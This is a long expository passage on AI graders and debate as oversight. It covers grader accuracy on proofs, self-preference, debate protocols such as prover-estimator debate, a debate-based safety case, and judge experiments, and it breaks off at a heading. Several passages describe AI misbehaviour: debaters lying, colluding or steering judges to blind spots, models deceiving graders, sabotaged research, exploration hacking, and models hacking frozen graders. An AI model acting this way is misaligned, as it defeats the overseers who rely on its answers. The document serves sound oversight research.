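Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested graders on work that experts find slow to mark. They took 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions and collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time. Human annotators, most with graduate training in mathematics, spent over 500 hours marking the solutions' 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one, and judged 58% of the steps correct.

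The experts marked 58% of the steps correct, so a grader that passed every step would agree with them 58% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Pandit and colleagues averaged each grader's accuracy on the correct steps with its accuracy on the wrong ones, so that passing everything scores 50%. GPT-5 did best of the 29 graders, with 86.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.6%, GPT-4.1 56.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 54.3%.

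The weaker graders rarely rejected a correct step, but they missed most of the wrong ones. The published averages imply that Claude Sonnet 4 passed about 97% of correct steps and caught 44% of wrong ones, while GPT-4.1 caught 14% and Llama 10%. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result after proving it for a single input, and a fairly strong grader passed the step without comment.

Longer reasoning improved grading. On a measure that penalises graders for doing well on only one kind of step, gpt-oss-120B rose from 61 to 75 between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. A majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that this is because a proof has to be followed step by step, so several quick readings can't replace a careful one.

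The form of the request also affected what graders reported. Gemini 2.5 Pro located the first error better when it had to label every step than when it had to name the error directly, scoring 63 instead of 52 on the same measure. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45 to 34. A grader's mark may therefore understate what the grader can detect, even when it has no reason to conceal anything.

Newer graders may well do better on these 200 solutions, but they will also have to grade newer models' proofs. In this test, all three models that wrote the solutions caught errors most easily in the weakest model's work.

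### Length and likeness

Graders can give too much weight to features that are easy to measure. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared graders' and people's ratings of how verbose models' answers were. The graders' ratings correlated at 0.87 with the answers' raw length, and the people's at only 0.44. People presumably don't count a long answer as verbose if it needs its length. The paper also found that graders' ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with the model's description of itself in a way that people's ratings did not. A panel of different graders does not remove a bias they all share.

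Self-preference is a grader's tendency to give its own answers higher marks than they deserve. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which graders also favoured models from their own family, even when marking against a rubric, and models that behave similarly to them. One proposed explanation is that graders prefer text they find predictable.

Researchers disagree about how much of a grader's preference for its own answers is bias. A strong grader often prefers its own answers because they are better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that Roytburg and colleagues attributed about 90% of measured self-preference to the grader's uncertainty on hard questions. Suppose a grader prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 30% of the time, and prefers another model's equally wrong answer 27% of the time. Then only three of the 30 percentage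 points come from favouring itself.

To separate a grader's bias from the quality of the answers, researchers need to know how good the answers are, and they sometimes use other graders to find out. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference against the verdicts of three other models, which it called gold judges. If those models share the grader's preferences, this method will underestimate the grader's bias.

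The annotators' labels in *Hard2Verify* avoid this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's correct steps. That is consistent with self-preference, though GPT-5's steps may have been harder to follow. Both Gemini and GPT-5 caught errors least often in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini may have missed its own errors because they were subtle rather than because it favoured its own work.

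The 90% figure is only partly reassuring for a developer who wants correct marks. A grader that passes its own wrong answer because it misses the mistake raises its own score just as much as one that favours its own style. Hiding the author's name won't help a grader catch such mistakes, and graders may make the same mistakes as the models they grade.

### Is checking easier than solving?

People usually reply to these problems that checking an answer is easier than producing it, so a grader need not be the stronger model overall. If this is true of a task, a grader could save many more labels. Dorner and colleagues show that when a grader makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε at most 1, each label used with the grader can replace up to 2/ε labels used alone. If the grader makes a tenth as many mistakes, each label can replace up to 20.

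The reply works best for tasks with a short checking procedure. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed route only requires following it. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), models of about a billion parameters learned to distinguish valid routes from invalid ones without learning to find routes. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that checking can also be easier than solving in step-by-step reasoning. But it shows that this advantage can disappear if the checker must reject valid steps that lead nowhere, because such a checker in effect guides the solver to the answer.

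Checking an answer can be harder than producing one when a question has many correct answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a solver needs to produce only one of them, while a checker must also handle borderline cases. For example, anyone who can program can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop.

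A grader without a reference source can check plain facts only against its own memory. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes an earlier study in which the model Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers to a set of factual questions than at producing them. The paper suggests that a gap may have existed and then closed for well-covered facts. It also cites cases of a different kind in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

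Creative work has no exact check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* argues informally that checking has a particular advantage over writing here, because a writer must search for something both good and new. But a grader that can recognise a good story more easily than it could write one may still have poor taste.

The measurements on proofs are encouraging but easy to overinterpret. When Pandit and colleagues had each of the three models mark its own solutions, it agreed with the experts on a larger share of steps than it had got right. However, a model that passed all its own steps would agree with the experts on exactly the share it had got right, so it needs only a little skill at checking to do better. If 55% of the steps are correct, a grader that passes 97% of those and catches 44% of the wrong ones will agree with the experts 73% of the time but miss 56% of the errors. Pandit and colleagues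 also found that models that were better at solving hard problems tended to be better graders, which suggests that a grader may need some minimum ability to solve such problems.

### Grading the strongest model

The developer of the strongest model can use an equally capable model to grade it. A rival company's model is less likely than a copy to share the strongest model's mistakes, but if it grades no more accurately than a copy, it still can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The developer must also trust that the rival's model does not favour models similar to itself.

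People have had time to study an older model's biases. But the developer must trust it to recognise the newer model's mistakes, and in *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 had trouble recognising the mistakes of stronger models. Qiu and colleagues found that graders can do worse than chance against larger models trying to deceive them. If the developer uses the grades as a reward, the newer model may also learn to exploit the older one's weaknesses.

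Tools can make either kind of grader more accurate. *Agent-as-a-Judge* reviews graders that reach a verdict through explicit checks, such as running a program or looking up a citation. The developer must then trust the grader to choose the right checks and report the results accurately. For example, a grader that has run the standard tests may be more confident in a flawed program that passes them than a grader that has only read the code.

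A grader with a reference answer doesn't need to solve the problem, but it must still recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. The developer must also trust the reference, and the errors in FrontierMath show that even carefully vetted problems can be faulty. Reference answers work well for measuring the strongest model on questions that people have already settled, but for other questions the developer has no reference to give the grader.

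## What debate asks of its judge, in theory

Debate is a way to judge answers when the developer has neither a reference answer nor a grader able to check a full response. Two debaters narrow their disagreement until the judge has only one small point to settle. In theory, this would let a weak judge decide extremely hard questions.

### The rules of the game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train models. Two debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's equally. Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. After training, the model can answer questions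 without debating.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's reply would have picked Alaska. The debate should therefore continue until one debater has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind.

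The debaters follow the one line of argument on which they disagree, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would be admitting that Bali was better than Alaska. This keeps debates short, but a short debate is good evidence only if both debaters chose the strongest line available.

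The proposal depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test, one that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

### How a weak judge could settle hard questions

To find out how much debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one model supplies evidence for the judge to check, such as a route through a network, the judge can also confirm answers in the larger class NP. With two opposing debaters, who may take more turns on longer questions, the judge can decide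 any question in PSPACE. This class contains every yes-or-no question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation took exponentially long.

The extra power comes from the opponent. Let H be the judge's test, q the question, and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on the debaters' statements. Alice can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

The question is whether Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts. By a standard theorem, any PSPACE question can be put in this form, with a number of turns that grows polynomially with the question's length. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes. The judge runs the test only once, at the end, much as a novice at the board game Go can count the score of a game between masters without understanding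 their moves.

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can shrink a large problem. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She must then split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one of them is false, and Bob points out a false one. They repeat this on the disputed half until only one number remains.

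| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 9 |

The judge checks whether 9 is prime, sees that it is 3 × 3, and rules for Bob. That took four additions and one primality test, while a direct count would take sixteen tests. A range of 2⁴⁰ numbers, about a trillion, would take 40 additions and still only one test. If Alice had said six, she could have given true counts throughout, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement.

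Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy because they don't expect practical models to answer every PSPACE question. Even in the small example, Bob can point to the false half only if he knows how many primes each half contains.

### What the result assumes

The judge has to be right about the final step. The algorithm H never misapplies its own test, but a person might. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference. The judge may be able to see whether the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing what the terms mean. But only experiments can show whether people do this reliably, or whether a debater could slip in a statement that merely looks logical. The judge also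 needs some evidence that the debaters can't fake, since argument alone can't establish, for example, how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

The debaters must be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice may be able to tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Developers can train a model against a copy of itself, which gives both sides the same ability, though speaking first or last may still be an advantage. The theorem makes a stronger assumption, that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

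Each debater must also try to win. Two debaters who cooperate can leave each other's false statements unchallenged, and the judge may never learn that the statements are false. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly, but this would remove the conflict between them and let them agree on a consistent set of lies.

Even an honest debater needs an argument that fits into the debate and ends at a point the judge can check. Some truths may have no such argument, for example because they rest on many weak pieces of evidence or on a concept the judge lacks. A claim about chance events can also be implausible only as a whole. If Alice claims that a hundred tosses of a fair coin all came up heads, Bob can't call any single toss implausible.

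When no short case exists, one debater, Alice, can argue that the question is too hard to settle, and the judge should reward that argument if it succeeds. But if her opponent, Bob, can't show that an answer was available, nobody may notice that Alice gave up too easily.

### How little the judge has to read

Because human attention is limited, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked in *Debate is efficient with your time* how much of a debate the judge must read. They count queries, each of which reads one bit (a 0 or a 1) of the question or the debate. A circuit is a calculation built from gates, which are simple logical operations with at most two inputs. If a circuit with s gates can answer a question, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 queries.

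The proof uses a method called cross-examination. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her calculation or gives the position of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that position, which takes log₂(s) queries, and then reads three more bits, the gate's output and its two inputs, to see whether Bob is right.

The judge therefore needs at most 43 queries for a circuit of 2⁴⁰ gates. The debaters do far more work. Alice has to write about 1.1 trillion bits, or 137 gigabytes, and Bob may have to find a single wrong one among them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. They also prove that the judge can't use far fewer queries. If every bit of a million-bit question affects the answer, the judge needs at least about 20.

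Even rare human mistakes add up. If each of the 43 queries needed a human judgement that was wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.99⁴³, or about 35%. This is too high for cross-examination, where 40 of the queries only copy out the position of a gate. If only the last three could go wrong, the chance would be about 3%. The 35% figure better describes a debate in which a person has to weigh 43 contested statements. As with the eleven experts earlier, a majority vote among independent judges would correct many of these random mistakes.

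A systematic error is worse because a debater can steer the debate towards it. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of gates but always accepts one particular kind of false step. The error would matter at most 1% of the time if the judge checked gates at random, but Alice chooses where her calculation goes wrong. If a false step of that kind can lead to the answer she wants, she will win every debate, even though Bob points to the right gate. Adding judges with the same blind spot would not change the result, and training would reward Alice for finding that blind spot.

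People's existing beliefs could create such a blind spot. Irving and colleagues worry that Alice may open with a falsehood the judge already believes, and that Bob's reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. They suggest selecting better judges, teaching them, or identifying questions they can't judge confidently. As with expert labellers, a judge's average accuracy therefore matters less than their accuracy on the steps a dishonest debater would choose.

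### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even a perfect judge can't help an honest debater who can't say where the opponent's argument fails. Researchers call a false argument obfuscated when neither debater can locate its flaw, even if both know it has one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example from Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020.

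Suppose Alice claims that a number x is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors, and a widely used form of encryption relies on this. Alice divides the numbers up to the square root of x, where the smaller factor must lie, into ten ranges and says that each contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these ten statements is false, but not which. If he has to guess, and Alice splits each range he picks into ten again, the chance that his range contains the factor falls tenfold with each round, to one in a million after six.

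The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem only because its Bob has unlimited computing power and could find the factor. With realistic debaters, the judge has no good rule to follow. Obfuscated arguments succeed if Bob must locate the flaw to win, but if he can win by insisting that a flaw exists somewhere, he can also defeat sound arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation emerged naturally in earlier experiments, so training may well lead debaters to it.

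One solution is the protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which gives the honest debater the larger expected payoff even when that debater can use only efficient strategies. But the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large change to a program, they would have to document why every piece of the code works.

### Prover-estimator debate

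In prover-estimator debate, which dates from 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely her claims are to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward, which is larger the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
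2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims, whose answers together settle it by a rule that everyone knows in advance.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of answers is.
4. The system works out what Bob's new probabilities imply for the original claim. If the result differs from his earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and Bob gains.
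5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat the process on it.
6. In the last round, the judge decides the remaining claim, and that ruling takes the place of Bob's new probabilities in the scoring.

In the factoring example, Bob can say that x is certainly not prime and that each of Alice's ten ranges is 90% likely to contain no factor. These statements are consistent because he also says that exactly one range contains a factor. Alice then picks a range. If the judge could check it directly, she would gain nothing on average by calling Bob's 90% too low, because she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time. She also misses the reward in the first step, because Bob gave her answer zero probability. Obfuscation therefore gains her nothing, even though Bob still doesn't know which range contains the factor.

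The same tactic would let Bob defeat some true arguments. If a claim depends on a hundred subclaims all being true, Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and conclude that the claim is certainly false, while still rating each subclaim 99% likely. If all hundred are true, each of his estimates is off by only one percentage point, so Alice has little to gain by challenging any of them.

The protocol therefore works only for arguments whose conclusions aren't too sensitive to errors in their subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a breakdown into subclaims ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

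For example, suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, compare this with a claim that only 50 of 99 studies support. One wrong study would overturn that majority, so ρ is 50. In a proof, every subclaim has to hold, so ρ is the number of subclaims.

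### What completeness and soundness guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate in which Alice breaks claims down d times. One, completeness, is that if Alice is honest, can answer all her subclaims correctly and has a stable way to break down the question, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If Bob understates a true claim, either his later probabilities or the judge's final ruling will eventually contradict him. Each round's reward is ρ times the previous round's, so Alice's gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

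Soundness means that even if Alice is dishonest, whatever her strategy, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can limit her average payoff to about her accuracy divided by ρ^(d+1). If Alice is right on 80% of questions, she therefore gets at most about 80% of what she could earn by always being right. This holds even when her arguments are unstable. If an honest Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it along with the false ones, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and using the protocol for less precise subclaims.

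Together, the results imply that if Alice chooses her best strategy knowing that Bob will then find his best reply, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. If ρ is 4, d is 5 and ε is 1%, she is right more than 95% of the time, but the theorem's conditions are demanding. She must know the answers to her subclaims on all but 2.4 questions in a million, and her arguments must be stable equally often. The guarantee also holds only on average, so Alice may still gain by answering a particular question wrongly. The bound on Bob's computing power grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

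The theory is still changing. The main theorem in the first version had an error caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error. The results above come from the July 2026 revision.

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob wins immediately if he can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues there. If Alice's original answer is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim each time, even if he doesn't know which ones are false.

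Each debater's best strategy is then to be honest, whatever the other does, and this guarantee covers every individual question. But Bob's chance of catching a lie in a single debate is low. With ρ at 4 and five breakdowns, it may be only 1 in 1,024. At that rate, it takes about 4,700 debates to have a 99% chance of catching the lie. If each claim splits into 99, the argument has 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, far more than the number of debates needed. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers can need substantially fewer checks.

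Running 4,700 debates leaves little room for error by the judge. A judge who wrongly rejected 1% of true final claims would rule against an honest Alice about 47 times. A lying Alice might lose only about five more debates. Other judges could recheck the rulings against Alice, but that would not expose a false claim that all the judges believe.

### What training adds

These results describe what happens when both debaters play well, but training has to get them there and keep them there. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else would have to be true. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The developer would have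 to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
- When they play those strategies, the model makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
- Continued training keeps that share small while the model is in use.
- The model can't cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

Training can miss the best strategies even when the rules reward them. Irving and colleagues feared a cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies, so that whichever starts lying again wins. Buhl and colleagues also warn of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it. A debater might hold back a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. One possible check is to keep training Bob while leaving Alice unchanged. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the debaters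 were not holding back. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and they expect it to require new techniques for looking inside models.

The claim about mistakes depends on a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments and on judges who reward correct answers reliably enough. People can't judge every training debate, so a model trained to predict their rulings would have to judge most of them. This reintroduces the errors of the reward models used in expert-labelled feedback. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, but wrote before its first version appeared, and so before anyone found the error in its theorem. They expect their argument to carry over to better protocols.

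Once in use, the model will get questions unlike those in its training, so the developer would keep running debates and updating it. This works only if the model can't do much damage between updates, which Buhl and colleagues call a low-stakes setting. In their example, one copy of the model advises researchers but can't run code. Another works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing what would otherwise be one or two weeks of human work. It sends back a report, and the developer then resets the data centre. A 1% error rate would still mean about five bad reports in 500, and those could be on trivial questions or on the most important safety research.

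Buhl and colleagues don't think their sketch can yet support a strong argument for safety, though they are hopeful about improving it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment safety cases depart from long-established practice in other safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to work out what could cause harm and how to prevent it, whereas work on alignment has tended to justify a system after it is built. The debate sketch covers training and use as well as release, but it starts from a single danger, sabotaged research, rather than from a survey of what could go wrong.

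## How judges have behaved in debate experiments

Most debate experiments test whether a judge picks the right answer more often after reading a debate, which is much narrower than a safety case. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) found clear gains when the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) found weaker and more mixed results on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debaters can help a judge who hasn't read the story just by quoting from it, so some of the gains may have come from passing on evidence rather than from exposing bad reasoning.

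### People who start out wrong

A judge who already knows the answer can give a correct verdict after a useless debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore asked judges for an answer both before and after the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each false statement fits a mistaken belief about the whole topic. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a working supersonic aircraft may well accept the false statement that in the 1970s the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flight. The true statement is that it banned such flights. About half of the judges in each condition held the mistaken belief, so the experiment could detect debate misleading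 people as well as correcting them.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, in three turns of at most 100 words each, and each judge read one debate. The judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for a statement chosen by the researchers, which could be true or false, and the judge could question that copy. The judges' accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain, but they became more confident.

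A score of 57.6% is modest, since guessing would average 50%. The study divided its 507 participants among five conditions, and the percentages imply that this result comes from 92 people. Of these, 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had forgotten their first answers and guessed, about 46 would have been right, and luck could account for the other seven. The rise is statistically significant, but some of it may come from people who gave up a false belief without finding a good reason for the true one. In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began. This also suggests that accuracy improves after a debate, though the rise was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

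A developer might do better by keeping only the verdicts that judges feel sure of. Among people who had read a debate, verdicts given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. This filter would be risky in training, because a model could learn to raise judges' confidence without making them more accurate, as the consultant did.

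### Persuasion, with and without an opponent

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is a problem for any scheme in which the judge hears from only one model.

It tells us less about debate, where an equally persuasive opponent can reply. To find out whether persuasive skill harms debate, researchers would have to improve both debaters together and see whether the side with the right answer wins more often. Suppose that side wins 60% of debates between ordinary speakers. If it wins 70% of debates between excellent ones, their skill helps the judge, and if it wins only 50%, their skill obscures the evidence. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but only tested this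 where debaters could quote a hidden text.

Debate could still fail if one side finds a rhetorical trick and the other doesn't counter it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote the speeches of one side, sometimes the culprit's accuser and sometimes the opponent, to use one of four techniques: anchoring the judge on an early piece of information, padding the argument, committing logical fallacies or using jargon.

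The 369 participants each read one debate and named the guilty party. On average, using the techniques raised a side's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which techniques matter.

The 8.6 points probably overstate the general effect of such rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues screened the debates before showing them to people. Six models judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched towards the side using the technique and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The screening is more realistic for a debater under training, since training would also keep whatever wording won.

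Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent pointed out the padding or the fallacy. Pointing them out might help judges. Only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had used a technique, but they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Those who noticed may also have been more careful readers in other ways.

The study also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the innocent suspect's accuser did. But each story had the same speaking order in every version, so these figures compare two stories with two others, and one pair may have been easier.

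### When debate helps a model judge

Model judges would have to decide most debates in training, and their results are less encouraging. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge their debates. Of the five proprietary models, only GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate after the debate, rising from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance. All three small open models became less accurate, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

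The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already and so had little to learn from a debate. To get judges who started out wrong, the researchers told models to hold the mistaken beliefs. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to change their minds if they saw strong reasons. A model that stuck to a wrong answer may have been following instructions rather than failing to see the better argument.

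In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. A stronger model answers a programming or logic problem and defends its answer. Another copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In the consultancy version, the stronger model defends its answer without a critic. Neither version forces a model to defend something it considers false.

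To stop a judge from scoring well by approving everything, Elasky and colleagues used a measure called macro-F1. It gives a judge one score for recognising right answers and another for recognising wrong ones, and averages the two. Each score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct, and R is the share of such answers that the judge finds. If 60% of answers are right, a judge who approves all of them is accurate 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 37.5%.

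| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked for itself, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

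Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers. This matters most in training, where approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake. The gain can depend on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

One condition Elasky and colleagues propose for debate to help is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but debate still failed in two, so that advantage isn't enough. In those two pairings, the critic and the judge were about equally good at checking.

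The judge must also test the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The gpt-oss judge had worked something out for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but only 31% in debate. Once a critic had spoken, it mostly summarised what the participants had claimed. If a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, for example, the judge should trace what the program does with that input rather than just report that the critic found a bug.

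Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. The same researchers add a mathematics setting in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post updated in June, and describe the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge. This can't simply mean the ability to solve the problems, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of its logic problems alone and still benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and didn't.

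A developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate, but would need a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so the critic's ability may also limit what the judge can achieve. The usual reason for not having the critic grade the answers directly is that it is a copy of the model under evaluation and might not be honest, whereas a judge who checks the critic's claims doesn't have to trust them.

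Later exchanges rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with those who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. In the theory of debate, repeated turns let a weak judge settle very large questions, but these problems may have been small enough for a judge to settle after one good objection.

### What training does to a fixed grader

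The critics in these tests were not rewarded for winning, whereas models in training are. A grader or judge that was accurate at the start may become much less accurate as the models learn what it accepts. Developers often freeze the grader, meaning they don't update it while the model trains against it.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied this without debate. Small models learned to answer school mathematics problems and were rewarded when a frozen grader approved their solutions. The grader saw each solution but no reference answer. In one accepted solution, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

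With Qwen2.5-3B as the grader, the grader ended up accepting 91% of the smallest model's test answers, up from 57%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With OLMo-2-1B, a grader of about a billion parameters, correct answers fell to 2% and the grader accepted almost everything. All but one of the graders were at least as large as the model whose wrong answers they accepted. The larger of the two models improved by 5.4 points when Wang rewarded it for correct answers, so in its case the problem was the grader. The smaller model made no clear progress with either reward.

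Wang found that better graders kept more of their initial ability to reject wrong answers late in training. When the smallest model was being trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost about 98% of that ability as a grader, and Qwen2.5-7B lost about 37%. But size alone doesn't reliably predict the loss, because a grader of similar size from another family lost 85%. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not separate the effect of a grader's own quality from the effect of its lead over the model being trained. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that the problem is structural whenever a model trains on its own judgements without reference answers, because a grader's verdict on an answer it has just read doesn't reliably track whether the answer is correct.

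### Training with a critic

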